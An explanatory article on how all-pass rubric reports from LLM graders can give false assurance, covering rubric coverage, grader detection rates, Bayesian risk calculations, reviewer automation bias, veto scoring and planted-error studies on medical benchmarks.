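# False assurance from itemised pass/fail reports by AI graders

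## What an AI grader's itemised report contains and why people want one

An AI grader is a large language model (LLM) that judges the output of a person or another model. Researchers also call it an LLM judge. Many AI graders work from a rubric, a written list of criteria, and return an itemised report. The report is a table with a pass or fail verdict on each criterion, a short reason for each verdict, and a total score. Researchers and software companies use these tables to assess more text than their staff could read.

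A reader who sees a pass on every line of a table can become more confident in the work than the table's evidence justifies. This is false assurance, and it can arise even when every verdict is correct.

Rubrics are much older than language models. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace them to educational measurement and sort them by how finely they divide a judgment. A holistic rubric gives one overall mark, while an analytic rubric gives a mark for each of several dimensions, such as clarity or accuracy. An atomic rubric, the kind that produces a table of passes and fails, reduces every criterion to a yes-or-no question.

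### From rubric to score

According to Chen and colleagues, 262 physicians wrote the 48,562 criteria for HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations for testing chatbots. Few projects can pay for that, so models increasingly write the criteria. In the recommended setting of Google Cloud's evaluation service, a model reads the user's prompt and generates a new set of pass-or-fail tests for it. As a middle course, Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, a guide to the AI company's platform for agents (models that carry out long tasks), suggests that a user without a rubric give the model Claude an example of good finished work and have Claude turn its merits into criteria.

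In Google's version, the criteria come from the prompt, before any answer exists. They therefore tend to cover mistakes that the question suggests, and can't be tailored to the unusual mistakes in a particular answer.

Next, the grader receives the work. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined 3,474 summaries on medical questions from Google's AI Overviews, which are machine-written and accompany search results. It applied 41,180 criteria, with a median of 12 per summary. Of these, 28,962 described content that a summary should show and 12,218 described content that it should avoid. The grader, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, received each criterion in a separate request, together with the question and the text of the summary. The researchers had removed links and citation markers, so the grader judged each claim without the sources behind it.

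Sending a separate request for each rubric item costs more than sending the whole rubric in one request. People pay the extra to limit the halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality raises the marks for the others.

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents an open-source program that follows this one-at-a-time procedure. Under the program's standard instructions, the grader decides whether the work contains what a single criterion describes, disregarding the work's overall quality. The grader must answer "met", "unmet" or "cannot assess", then explain the answer in a sentence or two that cite specific text from the work.

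The "cannot assess" verdict is useful, but not every system has it. In Google's programming interface, the verdict field holds only true or false, and the field for the reason is optional. Autorubric reserves "cannot assess" for rare cases, such as a missing attachment or garbled text.

Finally the program turns verdicts into a score. Each criterion has a weight *w*, positive for something desirable and negative for a fault. Let *v* be 1 if the thing described is present and 0 if it is absent. Then, for a rubric with at least one positive weight,

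score = (sum of *v* × *w* over all criteria) ÷ (sum of the positive weights),

with anything below 0 raised to 0 and anything above 1 lowered to 1. Rao and Callison-Burch's sample rubric for an essay on the Industrial Revolution allots 30 points to causes, 30 to effects, 12 to structure and 8 to Britain, and subtracts 15 for errors. An essay that meets all four positive criteria but contains an error scores (80 − 15) ÷ 80, or about 0.81.

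By default, Autorubric leaves a criterion that the grader could not assess out of both the numerator and the denominator of the score. If the grader cannot assess the essay's structure and finds nothing wrong elsewhere, the essay scores 68 ÷ 68, a perfect 1. An alternative setting counts the unassessed criterion as zero, which gives the same essay 68 ÷ 80, or 0.85. Under the default setting, a reader who looks only at the total cannot tell this essay from one that met every criterion.

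### An illustration: six passes and an overdose

The report below is invented. A parent asks a chatbot how to treat a fever in a four-year-old who weighs 16 kg. The chatbot recommends paracetamol (acetaminophen) and puts the dose at 2,400 mg every six hours. The usual dose for a child of that weight is about 240 mg. The rest of the answer is sensible, and the AI grader returns this:

| Criterion | Verdict | Reason |
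|---|---|---|
| 1. Names a medicine suitable for fever at this age | Pass | Recommends paracetamol. |
| 2. Warns against aspirin | Pass | States that children should not take aspirin. |
| 3. Advises the parent to offer fluids | Pass | Suggests small, frequent drinks. |
| 4. Lists signs that need urgent care | Pass | Mentions a stiff neck, trouble breathing and unusual drowsiness. |
| 5. Explains when to see a doctor if the fever lasts | Pass | Advises an appointment after three days. |
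| 6. Uses plain, calm language | Pass | Avoids jargon and reassures the parent. |
| **Total** | **6/6** | |

All six verdicts are right, but a parent who followed the answer would give the child ten times the proper dose, four times a day. No criterion covers the amount of medicine, so the grader had nowhere to record the error. A "cannot assess" option would not have helped, because the grader can only give that verdict on a listed criterion.

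*When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case, in which the same grader, using the same rubric, gave indistinguishable scores to a safe medical answer and a version of it with a hundredfold overdose.

### The case for itemising

A single overall mark would not necessarily be safer. A grader that gave the fever answer "9 out of 10" might also have missed the overdose, and the reader would have had less to check.

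The table lets readers dispute a specific judgement, whereas with a score of "9 out of 10" they could only propose a different number. A paediatrician who thinks the answer's list of warning signs is inadequate can go to line 4, read the reason, and compare it with the passage in the answer. If she is right, the remedy may be a stricter criterion ("mentions a rash that does not fade under pressure"), and everyone can see what changed.

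Itemising also lets people compare graders criterion by criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch had two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, grade three AI research assistants on 65 questions about AI research. The two graders agreed on 78.5% of individual verdicts. They disagreed on 27.9% of the criteria that called for critical analysis, compared with 14–15% of those about enumeration and depth. Someone running such an evaluation then knows which criteria most need a human reader.

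I think the best evidence that the table is useful would be a fault that shows up in a breakdown but not in an average, and there is an example in college chemistry.

In one of Rao and Callison-Burch's runs, the grader judged students' exam answers on 27 yes-or-no criteria and agreed with the human markers on 81% of verdicts. Agreement was 96.9% on a criterion about the charge acting on a silicon atom's fifth electron, but only 15.6% on whether a student had *partially* explained the link between potential energy and ionisation energy. On that second criterion, the grader tended to give credit when the human markers had not. An examiner can rewrite or drop it and keep the rest.

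Failed criteria can also guide repairs. Rao and Callison-Burch had a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, write peer reviews of ten scientific papers, and graded the reviews against ten criteria. The reviews scored 0.47 when the model was given a vague one-line instruction. A second model then revised the instruction using the failed criteria, and the score rose to 0.85, about level with the 0.82 from an expert's instruction. With a different grader and fresh reviews, the rise was smaller, from 0.58 to 0.74. The reviews improved on the same ten criteria that supplied the feedback, which is weak evidence about any quality of a review that those criteria leave out.

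Another argument for itemised grading is that it may reduce graders' tendency to favour their own output. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found this bias much more severe when a grader picks the better of two answers than when it works through a rubric. However, rubric grading was not clearly less biased than a plain numerical score.

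People also want these reports because they save labour. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* reports that one customer, Wisedocs, reviews documents 50% faster with a checking agent that grades against the firm's guidelines, though this is a vendor's account of its own product.

Rao and Callison-Burch caution that a model's stated reason is a rationalisation after the fact, so a sensible reason does not show that the grader reached its verdict sensibly. They also warn that a score between 0 and 1 can make people overconfident because it hides uncertainty and systematic error. They note that the program assumes a well-designed rubric but cannot guarantee one.

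### How a clean report misleads

A clean report is an itemised report in which every criterion passes. It can mislead if the work contains an error that no criterion covers, if the grader passes a criterion it should have failed, or if the reader sees the passes and stops looking for errors.

An uncovered error is a serious error that no criterion concerns, like the overdose in the fever answer. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), which classifies the faults of medical rubrics, calls the cause "missing criteria", meaning that the rubric omits a checkable requirement that the question implies. A rubric's coverage is the share of serious errors that would make some criterion fail if the grader applied it correctly. Coverage is hard to judge from the report because the table lists only what somebody thought to include. It can be low, as Farrow and colleagues found when they planted clinical errors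 in otherwise unchanged answers and most of the errors did not lower the score.

A grader can also give the wrong verdict on a criterion that the rubric includes. If the fever rubric had a seventh criterion, "Gives a correct dose for the child's weight", the overdose would be a covered error, but the grader might still pass the answer on that criterion, perhaps with the reason "Gives a clear dose and interval". The detection rate is the chance that the grader fails the relevant criterion when a covered error is present, and it is not necessarily 100%. Pombal and colleagues used criteria that a program can check, such as a ban on commas, and graders still passed some answers that objectively failed those criteria.

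The remaining danger is automation bias in the reader, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of seeking out and weighing information oneself. Psychologists distinguish two kinds of resulting error. In an error of commission, a person acts on the aid's bad advice, as when a writer accepts a spell-checker's wrong correction. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it, as when a writer overlooks a misspelling that the spell-checker did not underline. Clean reports mostly lead to errors of omission, since they flag nothing. But where an office treats 6/6 as a recommendation to publish, publishing the fever answer is also an error of commission.

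Rubber-stamping is approving a verdict without examining the work being graded. Automation bias can cause it, and so can having too much to review in too little time. Experiments on how often people defer to automated aids give mixed results that depend heavily on the task, but the fever case shows how rubber-stamping could let an error through. A nurse who read the answer would probably question "2,400 mg", but one who read only the table would see no sign of a problem.

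Some software can stop work without anyone reading the grader's report. On Anthropic's platform, a grader either passes an agent's work or returns a list of gaps for the agent to fix. Anthropic says the grader cannot see the agent's reasoning. When the grader passes the work, the session goes idle. The sample message in the guide *Define outcomes* begins "All 12 criteria met" and concerns a spreadsheet that values a company. The guide's sample rubric for such a spreadsheet covers the data, the assumptions and the layout, but not whether the formulas add up the right cells.

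The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A new criterion about dosage would address the uncovered error in the fever answer, and a more accurate grader would address a wrong verdict on that criterion, but neither would make anyone read the answer. When the rubric's author never thought of an error, a person reading the answer may be the only remaining way to catch it, and a table of six passes gives that person a reason not to read the answer.

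## How much an all-pass report should reassure

A clean report is evidence, and a reader who grows somewhat more confident on seeing one is reasoning correctly. The right amount of extra confidence depends on four quantities:

- *p*, the chance before grading that the work contains a serious error;
- *c*, the rubric's coverage;
- *d*, the grader's detection rate;
- *f*, the chance that sound work fails some criterion anyway.

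The values used for them below are illustrations, not measurements of any real grader.

Suppose *p* = 0.20, *c* = 0.6, *d* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.1, and an office grades 1,000 pieces of work. Two hundred contain a serious error. The rubric covers 120 of those errors, and the grader catches 96. The other 104 flawed pieces get clean reports, 24 because the grader missed a covered error and 80 because the rubric didn't cover the error. Of the 800 sound pieces, the grader wrongly fails 80 and passes 720. In total, 824 pieces get clean reports, and 104 of them, or 12.6%, are flawed.

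An error leads to a failed criterion only if the rubric covers it and the grader catches it, which happens with probability *cd*. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives

risk after a clean report = *p*(1 − *cd*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *cd*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

So the clean report has cut the risk from 20% to 12.6%, or about one piece in eight. The remaining risk depends heavily on the starting risk. With the same rubric and grader, a clean report lowers a 2% risk to 1.2% and a 50% risk to 37%, so an unchecked answer from a reliable writer can be safer than an unreliable writer's answer that passed all 12 items.

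The formula makes two simplifying assumptions. The first is that the grader fails flawed work only for its serious error. If the grader also wrongly fails a tenth of the flawed pieces that would otherwise have passed, *f* cancels out and the risk is 11.5%. The second is that each flawed piece has only one serious error. If each had two, and the chances of catching them were independent, the grader would miss both with probability 0.52², and the risk after an all-pass report would be 7.0%. Independence is an optimistic assumption, because a grader using a rubric with no criterion about doses will miss two wrong doses as easily as one.

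### Why coverage sets a floor

If the office buys a perfect grader (*d* = 1), the risk after a clean report falls only to 10.0%. If it instead keeps the old grader (*d* = 0.8) and extends the rubric to cover every serious error, the risk falls to 5.3%.

The perfect grader helps less than expected because the only extra pieces it catches are the 24 whose covered errors were missed. The other 80 flawed pieces have errors that no item covers, so they still get clean reports in which every verdict is correct. A stronger model, a better prompt or a second opinion on each verdict can't help with those 80. Lowering the risk from 20% to 1% would require the product *cd* to reach about 0.96, which is impossible with coverage below 96%.

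Mathematically, *c* and *d* are interchangeable, and poor detection also sets a floor, but in practice detection is much easier to measure. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends that developers compare a grader's verdicts with known correct ones and publish, for each criterion, how often the grader passes work it should fail and fails work it should pass. The first rate gives *d* for that criterion. The second contributes to *f*, which grows with the length of the rubric. If twelve criteria each wrongly fail 1% of sound work, and those mistakes are independent, the rubric as a whole will wrongly fail 11% of it.

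Measuring a rubric's coverage requires a list of the serious errors that could occur, and nobody has a complete one. *Rubricon* (2026), a system that writes and revises rubrics, extracts the requirements in a prompt and uses a model to check which of them the rubric enforces. It counts a requirement as covered only if a specific criterion would penalise an answer that violated it, so a criterion like "the response is well-organized" doesn't count. This test is strict, but like Google's generated criteria, it starts from the prompt and can miss serious errors that the prompt doesn't point to.

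*RubricCraft* (2026) looks for gaps in a rubric by comparing attempts at the task. It calls a rubric incomplete if the attempts differ materially in some respect that no criterion addresses. In its running example, two attempts differ in whether the totals update when the inputs change, and the rubric doesn't cover that. Comparing attempts can expose errors that the rubric's author never imagined, but not errors that every attempt makes.

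Chip makers have faced this problem for decades. Their "defect level" is the share of faulty chips among those that passed the factory test. *On Defect Level Estimation and the Clustering Effect* (de Sousa, 2000) derives it from Bayes' theorem, and one of the models the paper reviews becomes the formula above if each faulty chip has exactly one fault and no good chip fails. The paper also describes engineers who demanded 100% coverage of "stuck-at" faults, a standard simplified model of circuit faults. They would have felt entirely safe once they had it, even though other kinds of fault could still have escaped the test.

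The tester can be defective too. *Defect Level vs. Yield and Fault Coverage* (Nakamura, Savir and Fujiwara, 2005) considers chips that test themselves with built-in circuitry. In its worked example, 90% of chips are good, and the test covers 95% of possible faults when its circuitry works but 40% when it doesn't. Effective coverage, which corresponds to *cd* here, falls to 94.7%, and the number of faulty chips per million passed rises from 5,254 to 5,569. The increase is small, but chip makers start with coverage in the high nineties and, unlike someone writing a rubric for medical advice, have a list of possible faults.

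### What a dozen passes are worth

A long table of passes can look more reassuring than it is. Suppose a table has twenty verdicts, each with an independent 95% chance of being right. Before anyone sees the results, the chance that all twenty are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. On average, one verdict is wrong, and the reader can't tell which.

A table is more likely to be entirely right if the grader's mistakes tend to occur together than if they are independent. If each verdict had a 95% chance of being right, and the grader always got either all twenty right or all twenty wrong, the whole table would be right 95% of the time. But the twenty verdicts would then give the reader no more evidence than one.

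Statisticians put a number on this loss. If *n* quantities vary equally and every pair has correlation *r*, the variance of their average is [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] ÷ *n* times the variance of a single one. An average of *k* independent quantities has 1/*k* times that variance. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent quantities:

*k* = *n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*].

Twelve verdicts whose errors correlate at 0.9 carry about as much information as 1.1 independent ones (12 ÷ 10.9). As the number of verdicts grows, the equivalent number of independent ones approaches 1 divided by the correlation, so even a thousand verdicts correlated at 0.9 would be equivalent to fewer than 1.12.

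A correlation of 0.9 is high but plausible. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applies the formula to panels of different models, and *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) applies it to repeated ratings by one model, with measured correlations as high as 0.93. Verdicts on different criteria may correlate less, since they concern different questions.

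Correlation also limits how much a rubric's author gains by asking about the same danger twice. Two dosage criteria that each catch 80% of wrong doses would together catch 96% if the grader's misses were independent. If one favourable impression produced both verdicts, they would still catch only 80%.

### Averages and vetoes

A total score can hide a serious failure even when the grader has recorded it. *LifeSearch* (2026), a test of AI research assistants, uses the usual weighted average. Under that rule, an answer that fails one of twelve equally weighted criteria scores 92%, whether the failure is a missing heading or a lethal dose. An answer whose only failure is a lethal dose therefore ranks above one that gives the right dose but leaves out two pleasantries, which scores 83%.

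Changing the weights doesn't remove the problem in general. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves that under any weighted average of two or more marks between 0 and 1, a system can score higher overall while doing worse on the critical criterion. If system A gets zero on the critical criterion, which has weight *w*, and full marks on everything else, it scores 1 − *w*. If system B gets the same mark on every criterion, slightly below 1 − *w*, it scores lower overall despite doing better on the critical one. The proof doesn't apply when every mark is pass or fail and the critical criterion has more than half the total weight, but only one criterion can have that much weight.

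The alternative is a veto, a rule under which one fatal failure fails the whole answer. *CARE* (2026), a method for training language models, sets an answer's score to zero if it violates any criterion in a designated set and otherwise leaves the score unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) labels some criteria essential and sets the score to zero if an answer fails one of them or only partly meets two. *ADMITBench* (2026), which assesses AI advice for industrial plants, gives no total score to advice that fails a "hard gate" and recommends reporting every failed check.

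Examiners in the health professions have argued over the same choice. They call averaging "compensatory" scoring. *Comparison of Standard Setting Procedures to Establish Defensible Passing Standards* warns that it can let students pass a clinical skills test without correctly performing steps essential to patient safety. *The Storm Within* describes a practical exam for first-year nursing students in Norway that combines the two rules. Students need 60% at each station, but they fail automatically if they contaminate a sterile needle or give an injection without checking the patient's identity.

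When a criterion has a veto, one wrong verdict on it can reject good work. If twelve criteria each have a veto and independently fail 2% of sound work, the grader rejects 22% of sound work. With only two vetoes it rejects 4%. *Investigating assessment standards and fixed passing marks in dental undergraduate finals* notes that compensatory scoring tends to be more reliable than requiring a pass on every component, even though many educators favour the requirement. A sensible compromise is to reserve the veto for the few fatal failures and average the other criteria.

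*A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a compromise, the geometric mean, which multiplies n marks together and takes the nth root of the product. Marks of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.70 and a geometric mean of 0.52. With pass-or-fail verdicts, the geometric mean is no longer a compromise, because a single fail counts as zero and makes the whole score zero.

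None of these rules changes a clean report. The fever answer would still average full marks and trigger no veto. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that an all-must-pass rule acts only on what the criteria name. It proposes adding a "failure clause" to each group of criteria, describing something that fails the group whatever else the answer contains, such as delaying urgent care. A broadly worded clause can cover more cases, but someone still has to think of the danger.

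### When a report makes review worse

Suppose that a person also reviews the work, and that without a report she misses a share *m* of serious errors. When she has a report, the grader has already caught a share *cd*, and she is left with the remaining 1 − *cd*, all of it under clean reports. If she misses a share *m*′ of those errors, she and the grader together miss (1 − *cd*)*m*′. The report helps only if

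(1 − *cd*)*m*′ < *m*.

With *cd* = 0.48, as before, and *m* = 0.30, the break-even point is *m*′ = 0.30 ÷ 0.52, or about 0.58. A reviewer who stays as careful as before misses 16% of all serious errors with the report, compared with 30% without it. If the clean reports make her less careful and she misses 70% of the errors the grader leaves, the joint miss rate is 36%, which is worse than with no report. Of the 200 flawed pieces, she and the grader would then let 73 through, compared with 60 if she worked alone.

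A good enough grader removes this danger. Once *cd* reaches 1 − *m*, here 0.70, the grader alone catches as many errors as the unaided reviewer did, so the report can't raise the overall miss rate even if she stops reading. With a poor grader, a small increase in her own miss rate can cancel the benefit. At *cd* = 0.20, an increase from 30% to 38% is enough.

This calculation assumes that people act on every correct flag. If they dismiss one correct flag in ten, the break-even value of *m*′ drops from 0.58 to 0.48.

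It also assumes that the unaided reviewer is equally likely to miss covered and uncovered errors. That is doubtful, because rubric writers tend to think of the same errors that reviewers look for. Suppose she misses 10% of covered errors and 60% of uncovered ones, still 30% overall. The grader then mostly catches errors she would have caught anyway, and if she stays as careful as before, the joint miss rate is 25%, not 16%. If both of her miss rates rose by only a fifth, the joint rate would return to about 30%, whereas under the original assumption her miss rate could nearly double before that happened.

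Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, built a more general model of this kind for software that marks suspicious features on breast X-rays. In their illustrative example, 90% of cancers are easy cases and 10% are difficult. On easy cases, readers miss 14% of cancers when the software marks the right features and 18% when it doesn't. On difficult cases, they miss 40% and 90% respectively. Overall, readers miss 18.9%. Cutting the software's failures tenfold on the easy cases lowers that only to 18.7%, while the same improvement on the difficult cases lowers it to 17.1%. By the same reasoning, a new criterion helps most where reviewers perform poorly without it.

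Strigini and his co-authors also warn against assuming that someone given wrong advice performs as well as someone given none. So *m*′ has to come from experiments with people. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) already treats over-reliance on automation as a recognised source of bad outcomes.

### Discrimination and the decision threshold

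A reviewer who misses 70% of errors may be unable to see them, or may notice signs of trouble and approve the work anyway. Signal detection theory separates these two explanations. It assumes that the reviewer forms an impression of how suspicious each piece of work looks and rejects the piece if that impression exceeds a decision threshold. Discrimination is the distance between the average impressions that flawed and sound work make, measured in standard deviations.

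Let *H* be the share of flawed work that she rejects and *F* the share of sound work that she rejects. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), whose title uses the field's traditional names for the two quantities, gives the standard formulas:

discrimination = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

decision threshold = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that *z*(0.5) = 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. The formulas assume that impressions of flawed and sound work have equal spread; *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) sets out a version for unequal spreads. A higher threshold means more reluctance to reject. The figures in this example are again invented:

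| Reviewer | Flawed work rejected | Sound work rejected | Discrimination | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a report | 70% | 20% | 1.37 | 0.16 |
| After a clean report, reluctant to object | 30% | 3% | 1.36 | 1.20 |
| After a clean report, skimming | 30% | 20% | 0.32 | 0.68 |

The last two reviewers have the same miss rate. The reluctant one can tell good work from bad as well as ever and might only need an instruction to raise smaller doubts. The skimmer can barely tell good work from bad, so the same instruction would mostly make her reject more sound work. An experiment that counts only missed errors can't distinguish the two reviewers, so it should also include sound work. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies the same two measures to language models that oversee other models' recommendations.

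Some reluctance to reject work after a clean report is justified, because errors are rarer among work that has passed. With the original values, the odds of a serious error fall from 1:4 to about 1:7, so a reviewer should want about 1.7 times as much evidence before rejecting. The reviewer in the first row should therefore raise her threshold by ln(1.73) ÷ 1.37, or 0.40, to 0.56. She would then reject 55% of the flawed work and 11% of the sound work that reaches her.

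This assumes that her original threshold suited the original risk, and that the remaining errors are no harder to see. Her own miss rate would rise from 30% to 45%, but she and the grader together would miss only 23% of serious errors. The reluctant reviewer in the table raised her threshold by 1.04, more than two and a half times as much as the clean report justified.

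## Planted-error tests: mistakes that no criterion covers

A tester can estimate a rubric's coverage without a complete list of possible errors. She inserts a known mistake into an answer, grades the original and the altered version against the same rubric, and compares the scores. If the scores are equal, the rubric and the grader together failed to detect the mistake.

Farrow and colleagues ran this test on 6,344 pairs of medical answers. The questions came from three benchmarks (standard question sets for comparing models): HealthBench; HealthBench Professional, whose tasks come from doctors' own work; and LiveMedBench, which draws on clinical cases from the internet. OpenAI's model o3 wrote the original answers.

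Two other models decided which of 13 types of error would fit each answer, since an answer that mentions no drugs can't contain a wrong dose. A further model planted one error and left the rest of the text alone. A program then checked that the edit was within a size limit. For a wrong dose, for example, the model could remove at most six tokens (words or parts of words). Finally, another model confirmed that the error was present, read naturally and could affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

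The model that planted the errors did not refer to the rubric, so the test can measure the rubric's coverage. Other researchers have planted errors chosen to contradict a rubric, but these errors test only whether the grader catches mistakes that the rubric already covers.

### How often the score moved

The benchmark's usual grading model marked the two versions separately, one criterion at a time. To summarise the comparisons, Farrow and colleagues used paired AUROC. The letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", but the paired version needs no curve. Each pair counts as 1 if the original scores higher, ½ if the scores tie and 0 if the altered version scores higher. The average is

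paired AUROC = share of pairs the original wins + ½ × share of ties.

A result of 1 means the original always scored higher. A result of 0.5 means the scores don't separate the two versions at all. The grader could be guessing or giving both versions the same score every time.

| Benchmark | Original scored higher | Tie | Altered version scored higher | Paired AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% | 0.599 |
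| LiveMedBench | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% | 0.544 |
| HealthBench Professional | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% | 0.516 |

Ties were the most common result on all three benchmarks. On HealthBench Professional, where AUROC is close to chance, the score almost never changed. That benchmark's rubrics average about two criteria per question, compared with more than eleven on HealthBench, so an error is less likely to be covered by one.

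Even the 31.1% for HealthBench probably overstates how many errors the grader caught. The altered version scored higher in 11.2% of pairs, although a planted error doesn't improve a response. An edit may occasionally satisfy a criterion by accident, as needless advice to go to hospital could satisfy "tells the patient when to seek help". But inconsistent grading probably explains many of these reversals, and it would also make the original score higher by chance in some pairs. If chance favours each version equally, the planted error itself lowered the score in about 20% of pairs. Under the coverage formula, with the other values as before, a rubric and grader that catch a fifth of serious errors reduce a 20% risk only to about 18%.

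### Which errors went unnoticed

Twelve clinical reviewers, including five doctors and four medical students, assessed a sample of 117 HealthBench pairs. Each pair went to two reviewers, who saw the changed passage highlighted and judged whether it could affect the patient's diagnosis or management. They answered yes in 80.3% of reviews. The table shows their answers, 18 for each type of error, beside the HealthBench scores. It omits the thirteenth type, failing to ask for necessary information, because HealthBench yielded only six such pairs.

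| Planted error | Clinicians answering yes | Original scored higher | Tie | Paired AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triage (advises waiting when the patient needs care) | 100% | 72.8% | 23.6% | 0.846 |
| Wrong treatment | 94% | 60.5% | 34.0% | 0.774 |
| Missed contraindication (a treatment unsafe for this patient) | 94% | 56.7% | 38.7% | 0.761 |
| Over-triage (urges emergency care without need) | 72% | 46.6% | 41.8% | 0.675 |
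| Omission of a critical step | 94% | 33.6% | 55.8% | 0.615 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 78% | 31.3% | 56.0% | 0.593 |
| Overgeneralisation | 67% | 20.3% | 69.7% | 0.552 |
| Wrong dose | 100% | 19.9% | 68.5% | 0.541 |
| Overconfidence | 67% | 17.8% | 72.6% | 0.541 |
| Unsupported additional diagnosis | 72% | 19.0% | 66.8% | 0.524 |
| Wrong threshold (such as a blood-pressure target) | 100% | 15.8% | 71.9% | 0.518 |
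| Fabricated evidence | 50% | 18.8% | 65.6% | 0.516 |

The original scored higher than the version with the planted error in most pairs for only three types of error. Wrong doses and wrong thresholds were among the errors detected least often, although every clinician who rated one thought it could change the patient's care. On HealthBench Professional, a wrong dose raised the score in 3.6% of pairs and lowered it in another 3.6%.

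This pattern makes sense if coverage is the main problem. According to Farrow and colleagues, rubrics often cover treatment and under-triage errors, while doses, thresholds and unwarranted additions are hard to list in advance.

Trivial errors could inflate the failure rate. Fabricated evidence was the largest group on HealthBench, with 436 of the 1,921 pairs, and the clinicians were evenly split on whether it mattered. In one case, the planting model attached an invented study of 15,000 hair transplants to a statistic that was already correct. A physiotherapist thought this wouldn't change the patient's care, while a doctor thought it could make the patient more likely to consent.

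The clinicians also often disagreed about overconfidence, additional diagnoses and over-triage. But if one leaves out all four disputed types and combines the published figures for the rest, the original still wins only about 34% of pairs, so the disagreement explains little of the result.

A better objection is that nobody had verified that the original answers were free of errors. They earned about 61% of the available points on HealthBench, so they had already failed many criteria. If an answer had already failed the only criterion that a planted error would violate, adding the error couldn't change the result. Some ties may therefore be due to an earlier failure rather than a gap in the rubric.

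Planted errors may also differ from the ones that models make unprompted, and the mix of error types depended on which errors would fit the answers. The 20% is therefore an estimate for these planted errors, and the rate for real errors could be higher or lower. The differences between error types are more reliable, since the types rank in a similar order on HealthBench and LiveMedBench.

The results also depend on which model wrote the original answers. AUROC on HealthBench was 0.664 when OpenBioLLM-70B, a much weaker model, wrote them, compared with 0.608 for o3 under the same conditions. OpenBioLLM-70B's answers were less than half as long as o3's, and errors were easier to catch in shorter answers, but length explained under half of the difference. Testing a rubric on a weak model's answers could therefore overstate how well it works on a strong model's.

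A better grader helps with some errors. Farrow and colleagues regraded 2,039 HealthBench pairs with two other models. The better of the two, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an overall AUROC of 0.656, compared with 0.608 for GPT-4.1. For unsupported additional diagnoses, its AUROC was 0.780, compared with 0.512 for GPT-4.1. But for wrong thresholds, all three graders scored between 0.53 and 0.55. Ties were still the most common result for every grader.

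### Why criteria need facts

To find out which criteria separate true answers from false ones, Farrow and colleagues used MedHallu, a set of medical questions that each come with a correct answer and a convincing false one. They graded 490 pairs of answers under several rubrics. The most specific had about 29 criteria per question and came from RubricHub, a method that has models write long lists of particular facts.

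They then took the 195 pairs whose false answers were hardest to spot and deleted every criterion that a person could settle by looking up a fact. The remaining criteria covered matters such as tone, structure and completeness. AUROC fell from 0.792 to 0.662, and ties rose from 3.6% to 39%.

The deleted criteria made up 79% of the total, and deleting that much of any rubric would probably produce more ties. Comparing individual criteria avoids this problem. Among criteria that at least one of the two answers met, those about facts were about twice as likely as the others to separate the correct answer from the false one.

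The exact ratio is doubtful, though. In the published counts, the false answer met almost no criterion that the correct answer missed, yet it got the higher total in 19% of these pairs. These two figures can't both be right if the criteria have only positive weights.

A general criterion such as "The dose is correct" covers every wrong dose, but the grader must know the right one. A more specific criterion such as "Gives about 240 mg per dose" includes the right dose, but a rubric will contain it only if its author thought of the dose for that question.

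The MedHallu results show how much a general rubric depends on the grader. Farrow and colleagues wrote one with 12 criteria, such as "The response must be medically accurate and not contain factual errors." The rubric's AUROC was 0.794 with GPT-4.1 as the grader and 0.583 with Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model. On the hardest pairs, Qwen3-14B scored 0.397, which means it tended to prefer the false answer. With RubricHub's specific criteria, GPT-4.1 scored 0.826 overall and Qwen3-14B scored 0.785, so the facts in the rubric made up for most of what the smaller model didn't know.

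Those conditions were unusually favourable to specific criteria. RubricHub had access to the body of the research abstract whose conclusion supplied the correct answer. An ordinary rubric writer would not have that text, and Farrow and colleagues expect specific rubrics to do worse without it.

Tailoring a rubric to the question doesn't help if the criteria stay vague. OpenRubrics, another method of generating rubrics, writes new criteria for each question, but they are meant to be "universal principles". With GPT-4.1 as the grader, it scored only 0.669, well below the handwritten general rubric, which explicitly covered accuracy.

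### Two partial remedies

If a type of error is already known, researchers can add a criterion for it to the rubric. Chen and colleagues describe rubrics that researchers derive from a model's past failures. Farrow and colleagues tried something similar on part of HealthBench by turning each of their error types into a criterion. The grader then detected 90.6% of fabricated evidence, 86.4% of over-triage and 61.8% of wrong treatments.

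These results come from telling the grader exactly what kind of error to look for, so they provide little evidence about whether it would catch errors that nobody has classified. The new criteria also led the grader to frequently mark real evidence as fabricated, especially evidence from studies published after the grader's training data ended. A reader who learned to ignore these false alarms might ignore the correct ones too.

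The other remedy is to check the answer's claims against outside evidence. Farrow and colleagues used a simplified version of SAFE, a program that splits an answer into separate claims, searches the web for each one and checks whether the results support it. They ran it on 380 HealthBench pairs in which the planted error hadn't changed the rubric score. They left out errors of omission because the program can't look up a claim that isn't in the answer.

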